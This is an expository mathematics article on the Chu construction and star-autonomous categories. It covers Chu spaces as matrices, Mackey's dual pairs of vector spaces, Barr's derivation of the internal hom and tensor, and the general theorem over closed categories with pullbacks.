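# The Chu Construction and Star-Autonomous Categories

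## Matrices, tensor products and dualizing objects

The Chu construction is a method in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It takes a category with a tensor product and function objects, plus a chosen object, and produces a larger category in which every object has a dual. Michael Barr of McGill University found it in the 1970s while looking for more examples of what he had named star-autonomous categories, and his master's student Po-Hsiang Chu checked the details. Few people used it until 1987, when Barr and several others saw that star-autonomous categories are models of linear logic, Jean-Yves Girard's logic in which a proof must account for each use of an assumption. The simplest case of the construction can be described without category theory, because its objects are matrices. These matrices are called Chu spaces, and Vaughan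 Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed their study into a subject of its own.

Cartesian frames, a formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, are Chu spaces whose entries are possible worlds. Their operations take names and symbols from linear logic, and their tensors and duals come from the mathematics of star-autonomous categories.

### A matrix and its maps

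A Chu space over a set K is a rectangular array with entries from K. Its rows are its points and its columns are its states. Formally, it is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of points, E is the set of states, and the dot is a function that assigns an entry a·e in K to each point a and state e. When K is {0, 1}, the array records a yes-or-no relation. For example, if the points are people and the states are clubs, a 1 means that the person belongs to the club. K has no structure beyond being a set, so 0 and 1 are two different marks with no order or arithmetic between them.

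The vocabulary varies. De Paiva and Pratt (2006), in their *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces, write that the states may be those of an automaton or the places of a Petri net (a diagram of a concurrent process), depending on the application. They add that Barwise and Seligman, who rediscovered the idea in the 1990s, spoke of tokens and types. *Chu spaces, simple examples*, a page on nLab, the wiki that category theorists maintain, calls the rows objects and the columns attributes.

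Swapping the array's rows and columns gives another Chu space, called the transpose or dual, in which the clubs are points and the people are states. Swapping them again restores the original exactly.

Up to here a Chu space is only a table. The interest lies in the maps. A Chu morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ·) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

g(a)·f = a·h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

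A morphism maps points forwards by g and states backwards by h. The reversal is easiest to understand if a state is viewed as a test that assigns each point a value in K. Any test f on the target then gives a test on the source, whose value at a point a is f(g(a)). The equation holds when, for every f, the column h(f) of the source is equal to this test.

A small example will be useful later. The swap matrix has two points, two states and these entries:

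| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0 | 1 |
| **a₂** | 1 | 0 |

The Chu space given by the swap matrix has two morphisms to itself. There are four functions g from its two points to themselves and four functions h from its two states to themselves, which gives 16 pairs. Each g produces a two-by-two table whose row i is the row of g(aᵢ) in the swap matrix, and each h produces a table whose columns are columns of the swap matrix. The pair is a morphism exactly when the two tables are equal. If g sends both points to a₁, both rows of its table are 0 1, so its columns are 0 0 and 1 1. Neither is a column of the swap matrix, so no h matches. The same happens when g sends both points to a₂. The other two choices of g each match exactly one h, since h must fix the states if g fixes the points and exchange the states if g exchanges the points.

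Pratt uses this space on his web page *Chu Spaces* to show how Chu spaces go beyond topology. A constant function between topological spaces is always continuous, but here neither constant function is part of a morphism. He also notes there that g and h are far from independent. If the source has no repeated columns, which Pratt calls extensional, there is at most one h for each g, since a column's entries identify it. If the target has no repeated rows (separated), there is at most one g for each h. The swap matrix is both extensional and separated, which is called biextensional.

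### The words of category theory

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, an associative rule for composing arrows that meet end to end, and for each object an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another. For example, towns and the journeys between them form a category, where composing two journeys means making one after the other and the identity is staying put. Sets and functions form the category Set. Hom(A, B) denotes the collection of arrows from A to B. An arrow from A to B is an isomorphism if it has an inverse from B to A, and A ≅ B means that an isomorphism between them exists.

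Chu spaces over K form a category called Chu(Set, K). The composite of (g, h) with a second morphism (g′, h′) applies g and then g′ to points, and h′ and then h to states. It is a morphism because g′(g(a))·z = g(a)·h′(z) = a·h(h′(z)) for every point a of the first space and every state z of the last.

Some of the most helpful categories are thin. For example, the numbers form a category with a single arrow from x to y exactly when x ≤ y. Arrows compose because x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z.

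A functor is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows and preserves composition and identities. Between ordered collections, a functor is a map that preserves the order. For example, the map from a parcel's weight to its postage is a functor as long as a heavier parcel never costs less. The opposite of a category C, written Cᵒᵖ, has the same objects with every arrow reversed. Transposition of Chu spaces is a functor from Chu(Set, K)ᵒᵖ to Chu(Set, K). It turns a morphism (g, h) from A to B into the morphism (h, g) from the transpose of B to the transpose of A.

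A full embedding is a functor that represents one category inside another without losing, merging or adding arrows between the represented objects. For example, the inclusion of the whole numbers in the real numbers is a full embedding when an arrow means ≤ in both. If an arrow between positive whole numbers means "divides" instead, the inclusion is still a functor, since a divisor is never larger than the number it divides. But it is no longer full, because the reals have an arrow from 2 to 3 and 2 does not divide 3.

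Functors F from C to D and G from D to C form an adjunction when Hom(F(A), B) ≅ Hom(A, G(B)) for all A and B, compatibly with composition. F is the left adjoint and G the right. For example, filling n six-egg boxes takes 6n eggs, and 6n ≤ e holds exactly when n ≤ ⌊e/6⌋, the number of full boxes that e eggs will make. So multiplying by six is left adjoint to dividing by six and rounding down.

Lastly, suppose that objects A and B both have arrows to a third object C. For sets, the pullback is the set of pairs (a, b) whose members map to the same element of C. If every customer and every shop has a town, the pullback is the set of customer-shop pairs in the same town. In a general category, the pullback is the object P such that an arrow into P amounts to a pair of arrows, one into A and one into B, that become equal when composed with the arrows to C. The morphisms counted for the swap matrix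 form a pullback. Each of the four functions g and four functions h gives a two-by-two table, and the morphisms are the pairs (g, h) that give the same table.

### Tensor products and internal homs

A tensor product on a category is an operation ⊗ that combines two objects into one, with a unit object I. It is associative and symmetric up to isomorphism, and A ⊗ I ≅ A. Coherence conditions guarantee that different ways of regrouping and reordering agree. For sets, A ⊗ B can be the set of pairs, with a one-element set as I. For vector spaces, linear maps from V ⊗ W to a space U correspond to functions of a vector in V and a vector in W that are linear in each, and the dimension of V ⊗ W is the product of the dimensions of V and W. For numbers ordered by ≤, addition can serve as the tensor product, with 0 as the unit.

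An internal hom gathers the arrows from A to B into an object A ⊸ B of the category itself. Functions from one set to another form a set, and linear maps from one vector space to another form a vector space. The tie between ⊗ and ⊸ is the law

Hom(A ⊗ B, C) ≅ Hom(B, A ⊸ C).

For sets, this is a familiar rearrangement. A postal tariff that gives a price for each town and weight contains the same information as a rule that gives, for each weight, a price list by town. For numbers under addition, we can think of budgets. Expenses a and b fit into a budget c when a + b ≤ c, or equivalently when b ≤ c − a, so a ⊸ c is c − a, the money left after paying a.

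A category with all this is a closed category, short for closed symmetric monoidal category. Barr (1999), in *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic*, calls it autonomous. (He also writes there that A ⊸ − is left adjoint to A ⊗ −. By the law just given, and by his own statement of it, it is the right adjoint.)

### Dualizing objects

Let ⊥ be an object of a closed category, and let A* denote A ⊸ ⊥. Under the tensor-hom adjunction, the identity arrow of A* corresponds to an arrow A ⊗ A* → ⊥. For sets, this is the evaluation map, which sends a pair (a, φ) to φ(a). Swapping the two factors and applying the adjunction again gives an arrow A → A**, which for sets sends a to the function φ ↦ φ(a). The object ⊥ is dualizing if this arrow is an isomorphism for every A. A star-autonomous category is a closed category with a dualizing object.

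The budget example satisfies the condition. If ⊥ is any real number r, then a* = r − a, and r − (r − a) = a. As Shulman and JS PL (2023) remarked in an online discussion, every real number r works, so a dualizing object need not be unique, and a star-autonomous category involves a choice that the tensor product alone does not determine.

The category of sets and functions has no dualizing object. Let D be a proposed dualizing set. There is exactly one function from the empty set to D, so the double dual of the empty set is the set of functions from a one-element set to D, which is a copy of D. Hence D would have to be empty. But there is no function from a two-element set to the empty set, and exactly one function from the empty set to itself, so the double dual of a two-element set would have one element. This is one reason for wanting a construction that adds duals to a category that lacks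 them.

In any closed category, I ⊸ D ≅ D, so the double dual of the unit I is D ⊸ D. A dualizing object D must therefore satisfy D ⊸ D ≅ I.

Two identities follow from the definition, and both recur throughout the subject. The first turns arrows round:

Hom(A, B) ≅ Hom(A, B* ⊸ ⊥) ≅ Hom(B* ⊗ A, ⊥) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B*, ⊥) ≅ Hom(B*, A ⊸ ⊥) = Hom(B*, A*).

The first step replaces B by B**, the second applies the law, the third uses the symmetry of ⊗, and the fourth applies the law again. So duality reverses every arrow and is a bijection on each hom-set.

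The other identity expresses the tensor product through the internal hom. An application of the law inside the category gives A ⊸ (B ⊸ C) ≅ (A ⊗ B) ⊸ C. To check it, compare the arrows from an arbitrary object X into each side: by the law both amount to arrows from A ⊗ B ⊗ X to C, and objects with the same arrows into them are isomorphic. Put ⊥ for C and the formula reads A ⊸ B* ≅ (A ⊗ B)*. Taking duals of both sides gives

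A ⊗ B ≅ (A ⊸ B*)*.

In *The Chu Construction*, a short history of the idea, Barr considers it most efficient to assume only ⊸ and ⊥ and define ⊗ by this formula. An equivalent definition in nLab's *star-autonomous category* starts instead from a category with a symmetric tensor product and a full and faithful functor (−)* from its opposite to itself, such that Hom(A ⊗ B, C*) ≅ Hom(A, (B ⊗ C)*). The dualizing object is then I*, and A ⊸ B is (A ⊗ B*)*.

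### Barr's examples

For Barr, finite-dimensional vector spaces over a field are probably the prototype of a star-autonomous category. The dualizing object is the field itself, so V* is the space of linear functionals, or linear maps from V to the field. The map from V to V** sends a vector v to "evaluate at v". It is one-to-one because every non-zero vector has some functional that is non-zero on it. Since V** has the same dimension as V, the map is an isomorphism. The isomorphism Hom(A, B) ≅ Hom(B*, A*) transposes the matrix of a linear map.

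Without the restriction to finite dimension, the duality fails, and the closed category of all vector spaces has no dualizing object. The polynomials in one variable, for example, have the countable basis 1, x, x² and so on. A linear functional on them assigns an arbitrary scalar to each basis vector, and the space of these functionals has no countable basis. The double dual is larger still, so it is not isomorphic to the space of polynomials. Replacing the field with another space D does not help, because D ⊸ D must be one-dimensional, which happens only when D is one-dimensional and therefore isomorphic to the field.

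A complete inf-semilattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound, or inf. For example, the subsets of a set, ordered by inclusion, have intersection as their inf. In the category of complete inf-semilattices, the arrows are the functions that preserve infs, and the dualizing object is the two-element order 2 = {0 < 1}. Given an inf-preserving function p from L to 2, let x₀ be the inf of all x with p(x) = 1. Then p(x₀) = 1, and p(x) = 1 exactly when x ≥ x₀. The inf-preserving functions from L to 2 therefore correspond to the elements of L. A larger x₀ gives a function that is 1 on a smaller set, so L* is L with its order reversed, and L** is isomorphic to L.

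The dual of an arrow in this category is its left adjoint. For example, let L be the whole numbers together with ∞, and let p send n to ⌊n/6⌋ and ∞ to ∞. This function preserves infs, and its dual is multiplication by six, as a function between the reversed orders.

In the category of sets and relations, an arrow from X to Y is any subset of X × Y, for example the relation "is enrolled in" between students and courses. Both X ⊗ Y and X ⊸ Y are the set X × Y, and the law holds because each side consists of all subsets of X × Y × Z. A one-element set is dualizing. Every set is its own dual, and the dual of a relation is its converse, so the dual of "is enrolled in" is "has as a student". A matrix of zeros and ones is a relation, so it is an arrow between two sets in this category, but in Chu(Set, {0, 1}) it is an object, with arrows to other matrices.

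The category of finite abelian groups has an internal hom but is not star-autonomous. Its objects are finite groups whose operation, written as addition, does not depend on the order of the terms. The homomorphisms (maps that preserve addition) from one such group to another form a finite abelian group under pointwise addition, which gives the internal hom. Barr notes in his history that the category has no dualizing object. To see why, let D be any finite abelian group and choose a prime p that does not divide its size. D has no element of order p, so the only homomorphism from the cyclic group with p elements to D is the zero map. The dual of that cyclic group is then trivial, and so is its double dual, so D is not dualizing. The category also lacks the unit for the tensor product of abelian groups, the group of integers, because it is infinite. Finite abelian groups do have a duality,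 but it uses maps into the circle group, which is outside the category.

### Compactness

In the vector space example there is a further isomorphism, (V ⊗ W)* ≅ V* ⊗ W*. A star-autonomous category is compact when this holds throughout, that is, when duality commutes with the tensor product. An equivalent condition is A ⊸ B ≅ A* ⊗ B. For finite-dimensional spaces this is the statement that a matrix of size m by n is a sum of products of a column and a row. Sets and relations are compact too, since both sides are A × B. (Barr's 1999 paper has a passage that counts sets and relations as its only compact example, which contradicts his correct remark on vector spaces a few pages earlier.)

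LibreTexts' *Profunctors form a Compact Closed Category* gives the textbook definition, which begins with an object c, a dual c*, and an arrow from I to c* ⊗ c. For vector spaces, this arrow sends 1 to the sum of e*ᵢ ⊗ eᵢ over a basis, where e*ᵢ is the functional that returns the i-th coordinate. An infinite basis would give an infinite sum, which also shows why finite dimension matters.

Star-autonomous categories need not be compact. In a compact one, duality commutes with ⊗, so I ≅ ⊥* = (⊥ ⊗ I)* ≅ ⊥* ⊗ I* ≅ I ⊗ ⊥ ≅ ⊥, and the unit and the dualizing object coincide. They differ in an example from nLab, where the objects are the numbers from 0 to 1, ordered by ≤ and read as degrees of truth, with x ⊗ y = max(x + y − 1, 0). The unit is 1, the dualizing object is 0, and x* = 1 − x. For x = y = ½, (x ⊗ y)* = 0* = 1, but x* ⊗ y* = ½ ⊗ ½ = 0. The budget example is compact only when r = 0, because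 the dual of a + b is r − a − b and the sum of the duals is 2r − a − b.

The category of complete semilattices is harder to recognize as non-compact, because its unit and dualizing object are both 2. Barr states that it is not compact, even if one keeps only the finite semilattices. *Frobenius structures in star-autonomous categories* (de Lacroix and Santocanale, 2022) shows that, for a complete lattice L, the canonical map from L* ⊗ L to L ⊸ L is an isomorphism exactly when L is completely distributive. Complete distributivity extends the usual distributive law to infinite collections, and every finite distributive lattice satisfies it. The paper uses functions that preserve least upper bounds (sups) instead of infs, but reversing every order converts one version into the other.

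The smallest lattices for which the canonical map is not surjective have five elements. The map sends the tensor of y and z to the step function that takes x to the bottom element if x ≤ y and to z otherwise, and everything in its image is a sup of such steps. Let L consist of a bottom, a top, and three elements p, q and s between them, none of which is below another. The sup of any two of the three is the top. If the identity function on L were a sup of steps, each step would lie below the identity, so z would be below every x that is not below y. With z = p, the elements q and s are not above p, so both must be below y. Then y is the top and the step is constantly the bottom. The same happens with z = q, z = s and z = top. The zero function is therefore the only step below the identity, so the identity is not in the image. If only p and q lie in the middle, the lattice is distributive and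 the identity is in the image, because it is the sup of the step with y = q and z = p and the step with y = p and z = q.

An object is called nuclear, or dualizable, if its canonical map is an isomorphism. By a proposition in *On the tensor product of completely distributive quantale-enriched categories* (2025), the nuclear objects of any closed category form a compact category. The nuclear modules over a commutative ring are the finitely generated projective ones, so over a field they are the finite-dimensional spaces of Barr's first example. The category of all vector spaces therefore contains a compact category, although it is not star-autonomous itself.

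Chu spaces over {0, 1} form a star-autonomous category whose duality is transposition. This follows from a theorem Chu proved for closed categories in general. The unit of the tensor product is the matrix with the single row 0 1, and the dualizing object is its transpose, a single column. The unit has one point and the dualizing object has two, so they are not isomorphic and the category is not compact closed.

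## Pairs of vector spaces: how Barr and Chu found the construction

Chu's theorem applies to any closed category with pullbacks, but the construction began with one case, in which the points and the states both form vector spaces. These pairs of spaces come from functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional vector spaces. George Mackey (1945) studied them in *On infinite-dimensional linear spaces*, the published form of his doctoral thesis, when category theory hardly existed.

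### Mackey's pairs

A pair (E, E′) consists of two vector spaces over the real or complex numbers and a bilinear pairing, a function that assigns a number ⟨e, e′⟩ to each e in E and e′ in E′ and is linear in each. Each e′ therefore acts as a linear functional on E, sending e to ⟨e, e′⟩. A pair is a matrix with a row for each point e in E and a column for each state e′ in E′. Adding two points adds their rows, and adding two states adds their columns.

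If E is finite-dimensional, E′ can contain every linear functional on E. An infinite-dimensional space has too many, so analysts keep only those that are continuous for some topology, which is roughly a rule for when vectors are close to each other. A space can have many topologies, and different topologies can have the same continuous functionals.

For example, let E be the space of real polynomials in one variable, and let E′ consist of the functionals "evaluate at a", for each real number a, and their finite linear combinations. A linear map f from E to itself respects this choice if, for every φ in E′, the functional "apply f, then φ" is also in E′. Multiplication by x respects it, because the value of x·p(x) at a is a·p(a). Differentiation does not, because the values of p at finitely many points never determine p′(2). For any finite set of numbers that includes 2, the product of the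 factors x − a, with a ranging over the set, is zero at every number in the set, but its derivative at 2 is not zero. Differentiation does respect the choice if we add to E′ the functionals that evaluate the derivatives of p, of every order, and their combinations. An analyst would say that differentiation is discontinuous for pointwise convergence, but the original E′ excludes it without using any notion of convergence.

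The functionals can replace the topology for some spaces, but not for all. Suppose that E′ contains enough functionals to tell the vectors of E apart. Among the locally convex topologies (the usual kind in functional analysis) whose continuous functionals are exactly those in E′, there is a weakest and a strongest, and the strongest is called the Mackey topology. Barr (2000), in *On ∗-autonomous categories of topological vector spaces*, proved that the spaces with a weakest topology form a category equivalent to the category of separated and extensional pairs, and that the spaces with a Mackey topology do too. A pair is separated if only the zero vector of E pairs to zero with everything in E′, and extensional if the same holds with E and E′ exchanged. Within either class of spaces, a linear map is continuous exactly when composing it with any chosen functional on the target gives a chosen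 functional on the source. A space whose topology lies strictly between the two extremes gives the same pair as its weak and Mackey versions, so the pair alone does not determine the topology.

In *Topological ∗-Autonomous Categories*, Barr (2006) thinks it at least plausible that Mackey intended this, but also writes that Mackey's motivation is not entirely clear. Mackey appears never to have defined a map between pairs, let alone a space of such maps or a tensor product. A later version of the article, *Topological ∗-autonomous categories, revisited* (Barr 2017), repairs gaps in the earlier proofs and describes the replacement as "arguably Mackey's original intention". In the introductions to both articles, Barr calls it likely that Mackey saw the pairing as a replacement for the topology. He cites a 1946 paper by Mackey and two reviews by the French mathematician Jean Dieudonné as clear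 expressions of this view.

Mackey's definition also lacked the symmetry that a category with duals needs. According to Barr's history, Mackey did not require E′ to distinguish all vectors of E, and he defined the dual of (E, E′) as (E′, E/E₀). Here E₀ is the space of vectors that every functional in E′ sends to zero, and E/E₀ is E with two vectors identified whenever their difference is in E₀. For example, let E be the plane ℝ² and E′ the line ℝ, with ⟨(x, y), t⟩ = xt. The functionals depend only on the first coordinate, so E₀ consists of the vectors (0, y). Mackey's dual is then a pair of lines, and so is the dual of that, which means that dualizing twice loses the second coordinate. If the dual is defined as (E′, E) instead, dualizing twice restores the original pair.

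Later authors used pairs as a tool for studying duality, not as objects of study themselves. In his 1953 survey *Recent Developments in the Theory of Locally Convex Vector Spaces*, Dieudonné praises Mackey's work as outstanding and describes the theory's main motive as a search for general tools for functional analysis. In his account, the pairing of a space with its functionals serves mainly to define topologies on both. Mackey had by then moved on to the representation theory of groups. Varadarajan, in *George Mackey and his work on representation theory and foundations of physics*, dates Mackey's fundamental contributions to that subject from the late 1940s.

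### Two unknowns

In 1975 Barr went to the ETH in Zürich on sabbatical to study duality in categories. He was interested in categories equivalent to their own opposites, not in dualities between two different categories. He also wanted the duality to come from an internal hom into a dualizing object. Complete semilattices already had both properties, but finite abelian groups lacked the dualizing object, and locally compact abelian groups had one but no internal hom defined for every pair of groups.

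By the end of the year he had several more examples, including a category of topological abelian groups and one of topological vector spaces. Each had taken hard, ad hoc work. While he drafted a monograph on the subject, it began to trouble him that so elaborate a theory had only "a bare handful of examples". He had met pairs in textbooks on topological vector spaces by Schaefer and Pietsch, and he wondered whether the maps between two pairs could themselves form a pair. (He supposed at the time that the idea of pairs was Alexander Grothendieck's. A participant in the online discussion with Shulman and JS PL recalls that the category theorist William Lawvere always named Mackey's thesis, which the participant dates to 1942, as the original source of the Chu construction.)

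Let P = (E, E′) and Q = (F, F′) be pairs. A map from P to Q consists of linear maps f from E to F and f′ from F′ to E′ such that

⟨f(e), φ⟩ = ⟨e, f′(φ)⟩ for every e in E and φ in F′.

This is the equation for a Chu morphism, except that both functions must also be linear. We write [P, Q] for the vector space of all such maps. The dual P* is (E′, E).

The internal hom P ⊸ Q has to be a pair, so it needs a space of points and a space of states. The natural guess for the points is the maps themselves, but nothing obvious suggests the states. For the tensor product, the natural guess for the points is the ordinary tensor product E ⊗ F, and again the states are unknown. So Barr wrote

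P ⊸ Q = ([P, Q], ?) and P ⊗ Q = (E ⊗ F, ??).

He then used the identity A ⊗ B ≅ (A ⊸ B*)*, which holds in every star-autonomous category. If pairs form such a category, then

P ⊗ Q = (P ⊸ Q*)* = ([P, Q*], ?)* = (?, [P, Q*]).

The last step exchanges points and states, which moves the unknown to the front. Now compare this with the guess P ⊗ Q = (E ⊗ F, ??). The second entries give ?? = [P, Q*]. The first entries give ? = E ⊗ F, but this is the unknown for P ⊸ Q*, since the calculation started from Q*. To get the unknown for P ⊸ Q, replace Q by its dual, which turns F into F′. The result is

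P ⊸ Q = ([P, Q], E ⊗ F′) and P ⊗ Q = (E ⊗ F, [P, Q*]).

One equation settles both unknowns because duality places each of them opposite something already known.

The pairings follow from what the terms mean. A state e ⊗ φ of P ⊸ Q consists of an input e and a functional φ on outputs, and its value at the map (f, f′) is ⟨f(e), φ⟩ = ⟨e, f′(φ)⟩. A state of P ⊗ Q is a map (g, g′) from P to Q*, so g takes vectors of E to functionals in F′, and g′ takes vectors of F to functionals in E′. Its value at e ⊗ x is ⟨x, g(e)⟩ = ⟨e, g′(x)⟩. The state is therefore a bilinear function of e and x that gives a permitted functional on F when e is fixed and a permitted functional on E when x is fixed.

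The derivation shows what the answer must be if the two guesses are right, but not that they are right. Barr says so himself and then adds that, "amazingly, it all works!"

The reason is visible in the proof that Barr published for vector spaces in 2000. Take a third pair R = (G, G′) and unpack a map from R to P ⊸ Q. It consists of three bilinear functions: a sends a vector of G and a vector of E to F, b sends a vector of G and a functional in F′ to E′, and c sends a vector of E and a functional in F′ to G′. They must satisfy

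⟨a(g, e), φ⟩ = ⟨e, b(g, φ)⟩ = ⟨g, c(e, φ)⟩.

Swapping R and P only swaps the roles of b and c, so the condition is symmetric in R and P. A map from R ⊗ P to Q consists of the same three functions satisfying the same equations. Hence Hom(R ⊗ P, Q) ≅ Hom(R, P ⊸ Q). Since ⊗ is symmetric, this is the usual adjunction between a tensor product and its internal hom.

### The formulas with numbers

As a first example, let P and Q both be (ℝ, ℝ), with pairing 2xy in P and 6xy in Q. A map from P to Q multiplies points by some number s and states by some number t. The equation requires 6s = 2t, so t = 3s, and the maps form a line with s as coordinate. Since E ⊗ F′ is also a line, P ⊸ Q is a pair of lines. The pairing of the map with coordinate s and the state e ⊗ φ is 6seφ. Rescaling turns any non-zero pairing between two lines into any other, so P, Q and P ⊸ Q are all isomorphic.

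A more informative test uses the pair in which only the first coordinate is detectable. Now let P = (ℝ², ℝ) with ⟨(x, y), t⟩ = xt. A map from P to itself is a linear map of the plane together with multiplication of the states by some number k. The equation requires the first coordinate of the output to be k times the first coordinate of the input. The maps are therefore

(x, y) ↦ (kx, cx + dy)

for any numbers k, c and d. Exchanging the two coordinates is not a map of this pair, since it would make the undetectable coordinate detectable. With k = 3, c = 1 and d = 2, the point (5, 7) goes to (15, 19). The state 2 pairs with this point to give 30. On the other side, the map turns the state 2 into 6, which pairs with (5, 7) to give 30 as well.

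So [P, P] is three-dimensional, and P ⊸ P = (ℝ³, ℝ² ⊗ ℝ), whose second space is two-dimensional. The map (k, c, d) pairs with (x, y) ⊗ t to give kxt, which does not depend on c or d.

The points of the tensor product P ⊗ P form the four-dimensional space ℝ² ⊗ ℝ², and its states are the maps from P to P*. Such a map consists of two functionals g and g′ on the plane such that w₁g(v) = v₁g′(w) for all vectors v and w, where the subscript 1 marks the first coordinate. This forces g(v) = mv₁ and g′(w) = mw₁ for the same number m, so the space of states is one-dimensional. The pairing of v ⊗ w with m is mv₁w₁, which depends on only one of the four products of a coordinate of v with a coordinate of w.

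We can check the law on this example by counting the free coefficients in a map from P ⊗ P to P and in a map from P to P ⊸ P. In both cases the map on points determines the map on states, so we only need to count coefficients on points. A map from P ⊗ P to P is given on points by a linear map from a four-dimensional space to the plane, which has eight coefficients. Its first output coordinate must be a multiple of v₁w₁, which leaves one of four coefficients free, and its second is unrestricted, so five are free in total. A map from P to P ⊸ P sends a vector v to a triple (k, c, d), which takes six coefficients. Here k must be a multiple of v₁, which leaves one of two coefficients free, and c and d are unrestricted, so the total is again five.

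This last property can fail. If two pairs of lines both have the zero pairing, any s goes with any t, so the maps from one to the other form a plane. Textbooks usually exclude such cases by requiring pairings to be non-singular, meaning both separated and extensional. Barr dropped the requirement as a first approximation, which is why a map must specify both halves. For vector spaces one can safely restore it, since Barr later proved that P ⊸ Q is non-singular whenever P and Q are.

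The formula for P ⊸ Q may also explain why analysts did not build this internal hom themselves. A state e ⊗ φ corresponds to the rank-one linear map from F to E that sends x to ⟨x, φ⟩e, and sums of such maps have finite rank. Barr suggests that finite-rank maps were probably of little interest in the theory of topological vector spaces. Analysts did make spaces out of continuous maps, but Dieudonné's survey describes a family of topologies for them, from pointwise convergence up to uniform convergence on bounded sets. The function pair amounts to choosing only the weakest of these.

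### Chu's thesis and the years of neglect

Barr saw that the calculation used no special property of vector spaces. Any closed category with pullbacks would work, with any of its objects in place of the field of scalars. The general statement still needed a long verification, which he gave to Chu, who was looking for a master's project. Chu finished his thesis, *Constructing ∗-autonomous categories*, in 1978, and an extract became the appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph.

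Several of Chu's proofs relied on a forthcoming theorem by Szabo about the coherence of regrouping and reordering. In his survey of linear logic, Barr reports that Szabo's paper never appeared and that others later questioned its claims. He offers two repairs. The first is to assume that arrows out of the unit object are enough to tell any two different arrows apart, as the elements of a set are enough to tell two functions apart. The second is to use a general theorem that Jay published in 1989. Either repair justifies checking the equations on elements, as in the vector space case.

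Barr remarks in his history that the construction took the known examples of star-autonomous categories "from six to infinity". The count may be loose, because *∗-Autonomous Categories* (Barr, 1998) lists seven starting categories in the monograph. In *The Separated Extensional Chu Category*, Barr writes that the construction had seemed "too-simple-to-be-interesting". According to his history, people, including Barr himself, more or less forgot it along with star-autonomous categories in general. He had not compared its output with the categories he had built by hand, such as the category of topological abelian groups, and he calls this a mistake.

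The neglect lasted about eight years, until Barr learned of Girard's linear logic in 1987. That summer, at a meeting at the University of Colorado in Boulder, he gave Girard a copy of the 1979 monograph. A star-autonomous category models most of linear logic. In it, ⊗ interprets having two resources together, ⊸ interprets an implication that consumes its premise, and duality interprets negation. The operator "!", which marks an assumption as reusable, needs further structure. Chu's construction can often supply this structure when the starting category is one like the category of sets, where the tensor product is the ordinary product.

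This part of the story rests on Barr's memory, as recorded in a history he published in 2006, some thirty years after Zürich and nearly twenty after Boulder. He writes that he does not recall how he first heard of linear logic. He reasons that he must have known of the connection before the meeting, since he brought the book, and he thinks his colleague Robert Seely must have lectured on it in their seminar that spring. Barr's 1976 paper on the duality of vector spaces, Chu's 1978 thesis and the 1979 monograph support the outline. Within a few years of 1987, Pratt and his students at Stanford were studying the construction intensively.

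## The general theorem: from any closed category to a star-autonomous one

Chu's theorem applies to any closed category V with pullbacks and any object ⊥ of V. The category Chu(V, ⊥), whose objects are pairings with values in ⊥, is then star-autonomous, and V has a full embedding in it. If V is the category of sets and ⊥ is a set K, the objects of Chu(V, ⊥) are the matrices over K. If V is the category of vector spaces and ⊥ is the field of scalars, they are pairs of vector spaces with an arbitrary bilinear pairing.

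Statements of the theorem differ slightly in what they require of V. In his survey of linear logic, Barr assumes all finite limits, meaning pullbacks and a terminal object (an object to which every object has exactly one arrow). In his history he assumes only pullbacks, and *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) requires only "sufficient pullbacks", since the proof uses pullbacks of only one shape. Without the terminal object requirement, the theorem covers the budget example, the real numbers under addition. In that category the pullback of x and y over z is the smaller of x and y, but no terminal object exists because there is no largest number.

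### Pairings and their arrows

We use small letters for objects of V and capitals for objects of Chu(V, ⊥). An object A is a triple (a, a′, α), where a and a′ are objects of V and α is an arrow from a ⊗ a′ to ⊥. We still call a the points and a′ the states, although an object of V need not have elements.

An arrow from A to B = (b, b′, β) is a pair of arrows of V, f from a to b and f′ from b′ to a′, such that

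β ∘ (f ⊗ b′) = α ∘ (a ⊗ f′).

The arrow f ⊗ b′ applies f to the first factor and is the identity on the second. Both sides are arrows from a ⊗ b′ to ⊥. One applies f to the point and pairs the result with the state of B, and the other pulls the state back by f′ and pairs it with the point. For sets, this is the definition of a Chu morphism.

By the law relating ⊗ and ⊸, the pairing α is equivalent to an arrow from a to a′ ⊸ ⊥, or to an arrow from a′ to a ⊸ ⊥. For a matrix, the first sends a point to its row and the second sends a state to its column. Pavlović (1997) pointed out in *Chu I* that Chu(V, ⊥) is therefore a comma category, an older construction whose objects are arrows of a prescribed form, and derived a universal property of Chu(V, ⊥) from this. For a morphism (f, f′), Barr shows that f determines f′ if the arrow from a′ to a ⊸ ⊥ is monic, the categorical version of one-to-one,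 and that f′ determines f if the arrow from b to b′ ⊸ ⊥ is monic. For matrices, these conditions mean that the source is extensional and that the target is separated, respectively.

The dual of A is A* = (a′, a), with the same pairing but the two factors swapped. The dual of (f, f′) is (f′, f). Dualizing twice gives back exactly the original object, so Chu(V, ⊥) is isomorphic to its own opposite. Defining this duality doesn't require pullbacks or internal homs.

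In the budget example, let ⊥ be the number 10. An object is then a pair of numbers a and a′ with a + a′ ≤ 10. If we write u for 10 − a′, the condition becomes a ≤ u, so an object is an interval [a, u]. There is an arrow from [a, u] to [b, v] when a ≤ b and u ≤ v. The dual of [a, u] is [10 − u, 10 − a], so the dual of [2, 4] is [6, 8]. Every diagram in this category commutes because there is never more than one arrow between two objects, which makes the example useful for seeing what the formulas do to objects.

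### The internal hom as a pullback

The points of A ⊸ B should be the arrows from A to B, collected into an object of V. Let [A, B] be the pullback of the two arrows

a ⊸ b → (a ⊗ b′) ⊸ ⊥ ← b′ ⊸ a′.

The arrow on the left turns a map from a to b into a pairing of a with b′, by applying the map to the point and then using β. The arrow on the right turns a map from b′ to a′ into a pairing of a with b′, by applying the map to the state and then using α. As Barr explains in his history, the pullback collects the pairs of maps that induce the same map from a ⊗ b′ to ⊥. When V is the category of sets, [A, B] is the set of Chu morphisms. In general, arrows from I to [A, B] correspond to arrows from A to B. This is because an arrow from I to x ⊸ y is the same as an arrow from x to y, and the pullback imposes the required equation.

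The internal hom and the tensor product are those that Barr found for vector spaces:

A ⊸ B = ([A, B], a ⊗ b′) and A ⊗ B = (a ⊗ b, [A, B*]).

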